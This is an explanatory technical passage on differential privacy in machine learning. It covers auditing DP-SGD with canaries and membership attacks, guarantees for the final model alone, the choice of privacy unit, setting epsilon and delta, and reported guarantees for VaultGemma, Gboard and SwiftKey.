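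Confidence limits lower the estimated ε even more when the attack is imperfect. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attack output "present" for 1.7% of the models trained with the record and 0.2% of those trained without it. The ratio of these rates, 8.5, gives an ε of about 2.1, but the confidence limits reduce it to 0.31. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* works out an extreme case in which an attack with eleven hits and one false positive has a raw ε of 2.4 but a certified ε of zero.

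### Getting more from each run

Even with a perfect attack and 2,000 runs, this method would certify an ε of only about 0.4 for the example run, far below the lossless value of 1.83. For common outcomes, the example run leaks about as much as a Gaussian release with μ = 0.41, so the best possible attack identifies only about 14% of members at a false positive rate of 7%. The value of 1.83 depends on outcomes so rare that 2,000 runs would hardly ever produce one.

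Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, get around this by assuming a shape for the trade-off function. If the function is Gaussian, one pair of error rates is enough to bound its parameter:

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − f) − Φ⁻¹(m).

The auditor then converts μ into an ε at the required δ. With the same 2,000 runs and a perfect attack, this would certify an ε of about 1.0 for the example run instead of 0.4. In a test with Gaussian noise, Nasr and colleagues found that the direct method needed 100 million observations to get close to the true ε, while the Gaussian method needed about 1,000.

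An auditor can reduce the number of training runs to two by treating every step as a separate observation. The canary is a gradient with length C and a single nonzero coordinate, and the attacker reads that coordinate in each noisy sum. In units of C, the reading is centred on 1 if the step included the canary and on 0 if it did not, with standard deviation σ in both cases. A run with 1,000 steps provides 1,000 readings. The auditor uses them to bound the ε of one step, then composes the steps as in privacy accounting.

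These gains depend on the assumed shape. When Nasr and colleagues trained 2,000 models with clipping but no noise, their method could have returned an ε as high as 44.0 by extrapolating, while the direct method could have certified less than 6 from the same number of models. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* proves that the Gaussian shape is not generally correct for sampled batches, or when the attacker sees only the last of several steps. For example, with q = 0.5 and σ = 1, the likelihood ratio for one step never falls below 0.5, while for two Gaussians with different means it can approach zero.

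A second common shortcut, according to the same paper, is to choose the threshold that gives the highest ε and then report the error rates from the same models, so part of the result is luck. Testing the threshold on fresh models is valid, but it often makes the certified ε three to ten times smaller.

### How one run can serve for many

Training a large model even twice may take too much compute. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) uses many canaries in a single run. The auditor prepares m canaries, tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data, and trains one model. The auditor then scores all m canaries, guesses "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and may abstain on the rest.

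About half of the canaries enter the dataset together, so one might expect the analysis to need group privacy, which would make the result useless. It does not, because the coin tosses are independent. Fix the trained model and the results of all the coins except one. Before training, the odds that this last canary was included were even. Including it changes the probability of the model by a factor of at most e^ε, so by Bayes' rule the odds are now at most e^ε to 1 in either direction. Any guess about this canary is therefore right with probability at most

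e^ε / (e^ε + 1),

whatever happened to the others. The number of correct guesses then cannot tend to be higher than the number of heads from a coin with this bias. For ε = 2.11, the bias is 89.2%.

An auditor who gets 75 of 100 guesses right can certify an ε of about 0.70 with 95% confidence. This rises to 0.98 with 750 of 1,000 right, and to 5.8 with all 1,000 right, the same as for 2,000 separate runs. These figures are for δ = 0. With m canaries, a positive δ raises the chance that the audit is wrong by at most 2mδ, which is 0.02 for 1,000 canaries at δ = 10⁻⁵.

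The bound is exact for randomized response but loose for Gaussian noise with a positive δ, as *PrivacyGuard* (2025) notes. If each canary leaked as much as a record in the example run, the best attack would guess right about 58% of the time. If the attack had to guess on every canary, the certified lower bound on ε would be at most 0.33, however many canaries there were. Newer one-run audits therefore estimate a trade-off function from the guesses, as the two-run method does. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes another variant, in which the auditor groups the canaries into sets, includes one from each set in training, and then has to identify which one was included.

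The attack must also take little compute. The strongest membership attacks first train many models for comparison, which would defeat the purpose of using one run, so *Detectability without Interference* (2026) scores canaries by the model's error on them. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) derives conditions under which one-run audits can and cannot work.

Auditing in one training run is most useful for large language models. The memorization test on VaultGemma found no memorization, but it was not such an audit because it did not use coin tosses to decide which test sequences entered the training data. It therefore gives no lower bound on ε.

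### What audits have found

Audited values depend heavily on what the attacker can see and control.

| Audit | What the attacker sees and controls | Dataset | Stated ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | Final model's outputs, ordinary record | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | Every step, chosen gradient and dataset | Constructed | 4 | 3.6 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | Every step, chosen gradient | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 7.09 |
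| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | Final model, planted image | CIFAR-10 | 8 | about 1.6 |
| Steinke and colleagues, 2023 | Every step, one training run | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 1.8 |
| *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, 2026 | Final model, planted image | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.93 |
| *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, 2026 | Final model, planted image | MNIST | 10 | 3.46 |

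The 2021 audit that reached 3.6 used an unrealistic training setup, though differential privacy has to hold there too. The labels were the untrained network's own predictions, so the other records had almost no gradient, and a learning rate of zero kept the weights from changing. The 7.09 result is more informative about practice because it comes from ordinary CIFAR-10 images and a model with 79% accuracy. It uses a Bayesian interval, and more conservative confidence limits give 5.80. Better accounting therefore could not lower ε by much against an attacker who sees every step and controls one gradient.

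The values for final models are much lower. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues needed 2,000 trained models to certify a value of about 1.6, and on a dataset of random pixels they could not certify anything above zero. They note that it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from hiding the earlier models and how much from batch sampling, which their method handles less well. The two values from 2026 were each computed from 400 models using both shortcuts described above, so valid values would be lower.

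Hiding the earlier models may matter less than these numbers suggest. In 2021, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker one extra ability at a time. When the attacker planted an image, also seeing every intermediate model helped only slightly. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, with a stated ε of 2, letting the attacker change the planted record during training raised the audited ε from 0.25 to 0.37. Letting the attacker control the gradient raised it further. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* also cites audits from 2024 and 2025 that came close to the accountant's ε using only the final model, one of them with a planted image.

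### Guarantees for the final model alone

Privacy accountants add up the privacy loss from each training step as if the attacker saw the model after every step, but most developers release only the final model. Several theorems give a smaller bound on the Rényi divergence in that case, under assumptions about the loss function, which measures the error that training reduces.

The basic argument comes from Feldman and colleagues (2018), and Kong and Ribero (2025), in *Privacy of the last iterate in cyclically-traversed DP-SGD on nonconvex composite losses*, review it. Suppose Ann's record enters one step and shifts the weights by a distance of at most d. That step and every later one add noise with standard deviation s to each weight. If no step can move two sets of weights further apart, then all k of these steps can help to hide the shift. Hiding a distance x with the noise of one step costs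 αx²/(2s²), so dividing d equally among k steps costs

k · α(d/k)² / (2s²) = αd² / (2ks²).

In one pass of 100 steps, the divergence for a record in the first batch is one hundredth of the value the accountant computes. The divergence for a record in the last batch is not reduced, because no later step adds noise to mask the record's effect.

A gradient step never moves two sets of weights farther apart if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth, and the learning rate η is at most 2/L. L bounds how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. The theorem also assumes that gradients have a known maximum length M, so clipping is unnecessary.

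Altschuler and Talwar (2022) keep the weights inside a region of width W by moving them back whenever they leave it. Two runs can then never be more than W apart, so the analysis can ignore everything before the last stretch of training and use the noise in that stretch to hide the distance. The total divergence stops growing after about Wn/(ηM) steps. If W is ten times ηM, that is 500,000 steps for a dataset of 50,000 records, or 500 times the length of the example run. The theorem still requires convexity and, judging by the conditions listed in *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues), a noise multiplier above about 11.3.

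Deep networks are not convex, so later work has tried to do without convexity. Chien and Li track the leakage for losses whose gradients change at a limited rate, but their bound has no closed formula. To compute it, the user has to solve an optimization problem and know the constant that limits the rate.

Kong and Ribero allow clipping and non-convex smooth losses, provided the learning rate is small. Their batches follow a fixed cycle instead of a random draw, and their neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record. The result depends on how much one update can increase the distance between two sets of weights. If updates cannot increase this distance, each extra pass through ℓ batches adds a term proportional to 1/ℓ. With clipping, the most an update can multiply the distance by approaches √2 as the loss becomes convex. At √2, the term added by each extra pass no longer shrinks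 as ℓ grows, and much of the benefit disappears.

Liang and colleagues assume only that the loss is smooth, and use random batches. If the weights stay in a region of width W, their bound levels off at roughly

α(1 + ηL)²W² / s².

This is about the privacy loss when the noise of a single step has to hide the whole width W. The example run's ordinary total at α = 8 is 0.894, and for this bound to be lower, W would have to be less than about a third of s, ignoring constant factors. Since s is the noise that one step adds to one weight, a network confined to such a small region could not learn anything. Without a limit on the weights, the bound keeps growing with T. It is also proportional to q instead of q², which makes it roughly 90 times the accountant's total for the example run. A sharper version requires a noise multiplier above 8.

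Even the smoothness requirement excludes many networks. ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, make the gradient of the loss jump at some points, so no finite smoothness constant L exists. With smoother units, L depends on the size of the weights, and engineers rarely know it. These theorems are therefore of little use for an ordinary deep network trained with DP-SGD, and its ε has to come from the accountant that assumes every step is visible.

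### When hiding the earlier models gains nothing

Keeping the noisy sums secret cannot be proven to improve privacy for every loss function. Suppose the loss is linear in the weights, so that each record's gradient is the same at every step, and every step uses the whole dataset. Over T steps, Ann's record shifts the final weights by T times as much as in one step, while the standard deviation of the accumulated noise grows by a factor of √T. The final model is then as revealing as a Gaussian release with μ = √T/σ. Publishing all T noisy sums gives the same μ, so keeping them secret adds no privacy in this case.

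With sampled batches and a linear loss, keeping the intermediate weights secret lowers ε, because an attacker cannot tell from the final weights which steps used the record. For the example run's settings, releasing only the final model would give ε ≈ 1.3 instead of 1.83. A theorem that covers linear losses and does not restrict the weights therefore cannot give this run an ε below 1.3.

A non-convex loss can also undo the protection that Feldman and colleagues found for records used early. Suppose Ann's record affects one weight in the first step, and the other records' gradients double that weight's distance from its starting point in every later step. This doubles both the signal and the first step's noise, so the noise from later steps matters less and less. However long training continues, the ratio of signal to noise stays above 86% of its value after the first step. Under a linear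 loss, the ratio would fall to 10% of that value after 100 steps. Ordinary networks probably do not amplify early differences this consistently, but a guarantee for all smooth losses has to account for the possibility.

### What a low audited value means

The true ε of a training procedure lies between the audited value and the accountant's, apart from the small chance that the audit's confidence limits fail. In 2021, Nasr and colleagues wrote that a wide gap may mean the accountant is too pessimistic or the attack is too weak. Their results show that a weak audit can be misleading. When the attacker controlled a gradient on CIFAR-10, the 2021 method certified a lower bound below 1 for a stated ε of 8. Two years later, the improved method certified 7.09 with the same kind of access.

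An audited value can also fall because the training procedure has become harder to test with the usual canaries. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* adds a filter to DP-SGD that regularly drops the records with the largest gradients, up to about 10% of the data in total. The proven ε stays the same, but the audited ε on CIFAR-10 falls from 2.93 to 0 for a canary designed to stand out from the rest of the data. The paper leaves open whether the filter makes training more private or only catches the kind of canary that auditors tend to use.

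HAMP, a defence without a formal guarantee, provides a precedent for the second possibility. It hides how confident a model is in its answers, because many membership attacks rely on that confidence. A later attack used only the predicted labels, and the 2026 team's reproduction of it identified 28.5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

The audited ε also depends on the choice of canary, because some records leak more than others. The same paper audited a model trained on coloured digits, where most digits in each class had one colour and a minority had another. The audited ε was 0.043 for a canary from a majority group and 1.145 for one from a minority group. An audit with a typical record could therefore miss most of the risk to people whose records are unusual.

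A low result is useful evidence about the attacks, records and kinds of access that the auditor tried. It can help an engineer decide which threats to investigate next, but it cannot replace the accountant's ε. It is also unsafe to reduce the noise until the audited value reaches some target, since a better attack may reveal more leakage in the same model. If an audit of the clinic's model certified only 0.4, the accountant's ε of 1.83 would still set the limit on Ann's risk.

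## Choosing and reporting ε and δ

An ε limits the effect of one record, so its meaning depends on what the developer counts as a record. This is simple for the clinic because each patient has one record. Text has no natural record, so the same ε can protect a sentence, a page, an email or everything a person has written.

### The unit of privacy

Training code usually cuts text into fixed-length sequences, and DP-SGD clips one gradient per sequence, so by default the guarantee protects individual sequences. Engineers tend to choose the sequence length for speed or quality, but Ponomareva and colleagues point out that it also changes what ε means. The same ε and δ give different protection for sequences of 32 tokens than for sequences of 128.

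Suppose Ann has written 200 emails of 500 tokens each, and a language model trained on them has ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for each training sequence. An email can begin anywhere in a sequence, so it may span up to 17 sequences of 32 tokens, or two of 1,024. By group privacy, two sequences together have ε = 4. For more than 12 sequences, δ exceeds 1, so there is no guarantee.

| Unit of privacy | Guarantee for one email | Guarantee for all of Ann's emails |
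|---|---|---|
| 32-token sequence | None | None |
| 1,024-token sequence | ε = 4 | None |
| Document | ε = 2 | None |
| User | ε = 2 | ε = 2 |

Repeated text weakens the guarantee further. The training mixture for *VaultGemma* could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy is a separate unit under the model's sequence-level guarantee. Even if each copy fits inside one sequence, the guarantee for a document that appears seven times is only ε = 14 and δ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵.

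For user-level privacy, the training script samples users instead of records, combines each sampled user's gradients into one contribution, clips that contribution to length C, and adds noise to the sum of the clipped contributions. In a common variant, DP-FedAvg, each user's contribution is the change in the weights after a few training steps on that user's data. The accounting is the same, except that q is the chance of sampling a user and n is the number of users.

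User-level training gives a far better guarantee than scaling up a record-level guarantee, but it needs many users. Suppose the clinic's 50,000 records came from 5,000 patients with ten records each. Record-level training with the example run's settings gives no guarantee for a whole patient. Sampling 1% of patients at the same σ and T gives each patient ε = 2.11, but each batch has about 50 clipped contributions instead of 500, with the same amount of noise. Sampling 10% of patients restores the 500 contributions but raises ε to about 27. With 50,000 patients, the clinic could have 500 contributions per batch and keep ε = 2.11.

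Some systems fall between the two levels. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (Abouelenin, Abdelrehim et al., 2025) describes a model for Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard that aims for user-level protection. Some users had about 67,000 sentences and others only 20, so the team sampled sentences uniformly and allowed each user at most one per batch. With batches of about 64,000 sentences drawn from 280 million, a user with 20 sentences enters about 0.5% of batches, while one with 67,000 enters nearly all of them. The per-batch limit bounds a user's effect on a single step, but an accountant that uses the average sentence's sampling rate greatly understates the privacy loss of the heaviest users.

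### Finding the noise level for a target

Once the unit is fixed, developers choose δ based on the number of units, n. To keep δ below 1/n, Ponomareva and colleagues suggest n^(−1.1), which is 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ for n = 50,000. VaultGemma's developers did not leave such a margin. Its 13 trillion training tokens would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so its δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ is about 1/n.

The developer then picks a target ε and looks for settings that meet it. The table shows how changes to the example run affect its ε, computed with Rényi accounting at δ = 10⁻⁵.

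| Change to the example run | ε | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | |
| σ from 1 to 2 | 0.69 | Twice the noise in every step |
| T from 1,000 to 2,000 | 2.87 | Twice the computation |
| q from 0.01 to 0.02 | 4.32 | Half the noise in the average gradient, twice the computation |
| σ to 2 and q to 0.02 | 1.46 | Same noise in the average gradient, twice the computation |

Doubling T multiplies ε by about √2, and doubling q roughly doubles ε. Doubling σ divides ε by three, partly because the factor e^(1/σ²) − 1 in the Rényi curve falls from 1.72 to 0.28. The jump in the curve also moves from order 10 to about 38, so the conversion to (ε, δ) can use higher orders, where the penalty is smaller.

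The last row shows why private training uses such large batches. With twice the computation, a team can lower ε from 2.11 to 1.46 without making the average gradient noisier. If σ stays fixed, however, a larger batch uses up the privacy budget faster. In the SwiftKey experiments, larger batches lowered the model's error, but training reached the target ε after fewer steps.

The available computation usually sets q and T, and a binary search then finds σ. For a target of ε = 1 in the example run, σ = 1 is too small (ε = 2.11) and σ = 2 is larger than necessary (ε = 0.69). The midpoint, σ = 1.5, gives ε = 1.01, so the search continues above 1.5 and settles at about σ = 1.51. Google's differential privacy library includes a routine for this search. The final σ should be rounded up, because rounding down could push ε above the target.

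The choice of accountant also affects how much noise the search requires. VaultGemma's team used a lossless accountant and reported ε = 2.0. With about 12.7 billion sequences, a Rényi accountant would give ε ≈ 3.4 for the same run, because the run's small σ puts the jump in the curve at a low order. A team using the Rényi accountant to reach ε = 2.0 would therefore have added more noise than necessary.

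Choosing q, T and σ together is harder, since many combinations meet the same target. The VaultGemma team trained smaller models, varying their size, the length of training and the ratio of noise to batch size, and fitted a formula for the final error. The formula predicted the error of the full run to within 1%.

### What developers state

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, has the longest public record of such guarantees. Google trains its language models on users' phones, which take part only when idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, so it cannot sample them at random. Google therefore uses DP-FTRL, which is similar to DP-SGD but correlates the noise across rounds of training. The guarantee depends on how many times one phone takes part and how many rounds separate its contributions.

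*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) dates the first production model with a formal guarantee to February 2022. That model predicted the next word in Spanish, with a zero-concentrated differential privacy constant of c = 0.81, or ε = 8.9. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe more than twenty later models, with ε from 4.49 to 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The model for Portuguese in Portugal has the weakest guarantee. Only about 830,000 phones were available to train it, and each round needed at least 6,500, so the same phones had to take part more often.

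Even with identical noise, ε can vary widely between groups of users. According to *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024), Google launched four Gboard models with a noise multiplier of 7.379. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε was 4.84 for English, 5.73 for Spanish in Argentina, 6.84 for Spanish in most other Latin American countries, and 11.58 for Spanish in Mexico.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) describes Gboard's newest training system. Phones upload encrypted data once, and the training program then spreads the use of these uploads evenly across rounds. Over 5,000 rounds with 11.8 million uploads, no phone took part more than three times, and at least 1,822 rounds separated its contributions. In the old system, a phone could take part eight times, with as few as 561 rounds in between. For the same guarantee of c = 0.232, the new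 schedule needs a noise multiplier of 5.16, compared with 9.54 for the old one.

| Model | Unit | Stated guarantee | Measured quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VaultGemma* | 1,024-token sequence, zero-out | ε ≤ 2.0 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, lossless accountant | 39.1 on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), against 61.0 for Gemma 3 1B |
| Gboard, US English, Xu and colleagues | Device, zero-out | c = 1.31 | Users picked 0.39% fewer suggestions than with a non-private network; accuracy was 0.11% higher |
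| Gboard, English, Daly and colleagues | Device | c = 0.215 | No significant change in typing speed or corrections from the production model, which has c = 0.641 |
| SwiftKey, Abouelenin and colleagues | Sentence, at most one per user in a batch | ε = 14 at δ = 10⁻⁸ | Next-word score of 16.31, against 17.05 without privacy |

The ε values in this table can't be used to rank the models because the guarantees cover different units of data. VaultGemma has the lowest ε, but its guarantee covers only a single training sequence, while the Gboard guarantees cover all the training data from a phone. The quality figures also use different baselines. The newest Gboard model matched an older private model, so that test does not measure all the quality lost to private training.

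Daly and colleagues describe the new privacy budget as three times smaller, which is true of c. But ε falls by less than a factor of two, from about 7.5 for the old model to about 4.1 for the new one, when both are treated as Gaussian releases at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

More data can reduce the loss in quality caused by differential privacy. Private training lowered SwiftKey's next-word score by 0.74 points when the model was trained on data from 1.9 million users, and by 0.10 points with 6.8 million.

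### The dispute over large values

Several of these guarantees have an ε near or above 10. Ponomareva and colleagues sort guarantees into three tiers, calling them strong if ε is at most 1 and reasonable for many applications if ε is above 1 and up to 10. Above 10, they consider the guarantee too weak to rely on by itself and say developers may need audits or other safeguards before release. The tiers apply when the guarantee protects all of a user's data or when each user contributes at most one record, so they don't directly apply to VaultGemma's sequence-level ε of 2.

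The limit of ε = 10 reflects what developers can achieve rather than a calculation of acceptable risk. Ponomareva and colleagues describe it as a widely used but undocumented goal, and say that complex models still work acceptably near it. Stricter targets can greatly reduce accuracy. The best private ImageNet classifier they knew of that was trained without extra data reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8, while the same network reached 76.8% when trained without privacy.

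At ε = 10, the definition allows one record to make an outcome up to 22,026 times as likely, so a harm with a 1 in 100,000 chance without Ann's record could have a 22% chance with it. Ponomareva and colleagues report that Blanco-Justicia and colleagues call such guarantees differential privacy in name only. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues also found that ordinary techniques against overfitting, such as dropout, sometimes protected models about as well as private training with a large ε and needed less computation.

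Defenders reply that private training protects data much better in practice than a large ε suggests. In experiments that Ponomareva and colleagues cite, training with ε = 320 made text extraction from a language model 15 times less successful, and even ε = 10⁹ noticeably reduced memorization. They explain, plausibly, that someone extracting text has to recover a long passage and usually knows far less than the attacker that differential privacy is defined to guard against.

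These experiments support the use of clipping and noise, but they provide little evidence on whether ε = 10 is an acceptable guarantee. A factor of e^320 is too large to be a useful limit, so the protection at that level is an experimental finding, like the protection from dropout, and a better attack could overturn it. Clipping alone defeats many membership attacks, according to work by Cummings and colleagues that the survey also cites.

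Defenders also argue that the accountant overestimates privacy loss, and Ponomareva and colleagues expected better accounting to show that the true guarantees are stronger. The theorems and audits in the previous section have not yet established this for ordinary deep networks. Even so, the critics' factor of 22,026 is misleading for DP-SGD because it comes from a single (ε, δ) pair.

### Reporting more than one pair

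*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a CIFAR-10 classifier that De and colleagues trained with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The paper summarizes the classifier's full trade-off function with a Gaussian parameter of μ = 1.57. A very different mechanism, which publishes whether Ann's record is in the data but gives the wrong answer about once in 2,982 releases, has practically the same ε at this δ. The table shows the highest true positive rate an attacker can reach against each.

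| False positive rate | Classifier, μ = 1.57 | Published answer with rare lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.4% | 99.97% |
| 1% | 22% | 99.97% |
| 10% | 61% | 99.97% |

A reader who knows only the pair (8, 10⁻⁵) has to assume the worst case in the last column. If the reader also knows the classifier's μ, the worst case is much milder, but an attacker who identifies 22% of members at a 1% false positive rate is still a serious risk for a clinic's patients.

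Gomez and colleagues therefore propose reporting the Gaussian differential privacy parameter μ instead of an (ε, δ) pair. An accountant first computes the whole trade-off function, then finds the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve is a valid lower bound on it. This avoids the error of approximating μ with the central limit theorem. Reporting μ also lets readers compare guarantees for datasets with different δ. For a Gaussian release, ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ corresponds to μ = 1.26, while ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ = 1.31, so the first guarantee is stronger despite its larger ε.

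The proposal includes a test of how well the Gaussian curve fits the mechanism's actual trade-off curve. If the *regret*, a measure of the distance between the two, is below 0.01, then μ overstates the largest possible membership advantage by at most two percentage points. Gomez and colleagues found regret this low for DP-SGD with σ of at least 2 and at least 400 steps. The example run, with σ = 1, and VaultGemma, with σ ≈ 0.61, fall outside that range. A mechanism known only to satisfy one (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero may have no finite μ.

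With sampled batches, μ strictly can be no smaller than √T/σ, which is about 4.8 for the classifier. This is because a μ guarantee implies a Rényi curve of at most μ²α/2, while the curve of T sampled steps approaches Tα/(2σ²) at high orders. The bound μ = 1.57 fails only at false positive rates far too small for any audit to measure, so this hardly matters in practice, but a report should give the range of error rates over which the accountant checked the bound.

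Kulynych and colleagues propose stating the risk of an attack directly, in terms that data-protection guidelines already use, such as re-identification. For the classifier, an attacker with a 10% chance of guessing a secret beforehand has at most a 61% chance afterwards. The 10% is an assumption about the attacker, so a report can also give the largest possible increase over all initial chances, which is about 57 percentage points here. A developer can choose σ to meet such a limit, as Kulynych and colleagues did for their film-review classifier.

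Publishing the whole curve would avoid having to choose a summary, and Riess and colleagues show how to derive the best possible curve from a Rényi curve. Gomez and colleagues consider a full curve impractical as the headline figure. A developer can get most of the benefit by publishing σ, q, T and the sampling method along with ε and δ. Anyone can then recompute the curve, find ε at another δ or work out the risk from a particular attacker.

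### A complete statement

In March 2025, the US standards agency NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues. As an example of a claim that needs evaluating, NIST describes a software vendor who promises that nobody could re-identify a person in the database. The 2023 draft arranged the factors to check as a pyramid. Nextgov's *NIST issues guidance on a mathematical approach to data privacy* (2023) describes the pyramid as having ε at the top, the algorithms and their correctness in the middle, and the way an organization collects and secures its data at the base.

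Ponomareva and colleagues give a more detailed checklist for trained models. The table applies it to the example run, assuming the clinic tuned its settings on public data and passed the code checks.

| Item | Statement for the example run |
|---|---|
| Who is trusted | The clinic holds the raw records and runs the training correctly |
| Uses of the data covered | One training run; tuning used only public data |
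| Output covered | The final model and every noisy sum |
| Unit | One record, with one record per patient |
| Neighbouring datasets | Add or remove one record |
| Accountant | Lossless, with numerical error below 0.01 |
| Assumptions | Poisson sampling, confirmed in the code |
| Guarantee | ε = 1.84 at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
| Settings | n = 50,000, q = 0.01, σ = 1, T = 1,000 |
| Verification | Public training and accounting code |

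Xu and colleagues follow this checklist for Gboard, including the items that weaken their claim. Their guarantee covers a single training run, but not tuning or choosing the final model from test results. It applies to each phone rather than each person, so someone who uses two phones has less protection. It also assumes that Google runs the mechanism correctly, and outsiders could not verify this on Google's servers.

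The 2026 system addresses that last weakness. Before a phone uploads anything, it checks that a public log lists the programs allowed to read the data. Only those programs, running in protected hardware, can obtain the decryption keys, and outside experts can inspect their code to see how it clips, adds noise and releases results. Users therefore no longer have to rely on Google's assurance about which program processes their data. They still have to trust the protected hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current versions have known security limitations.
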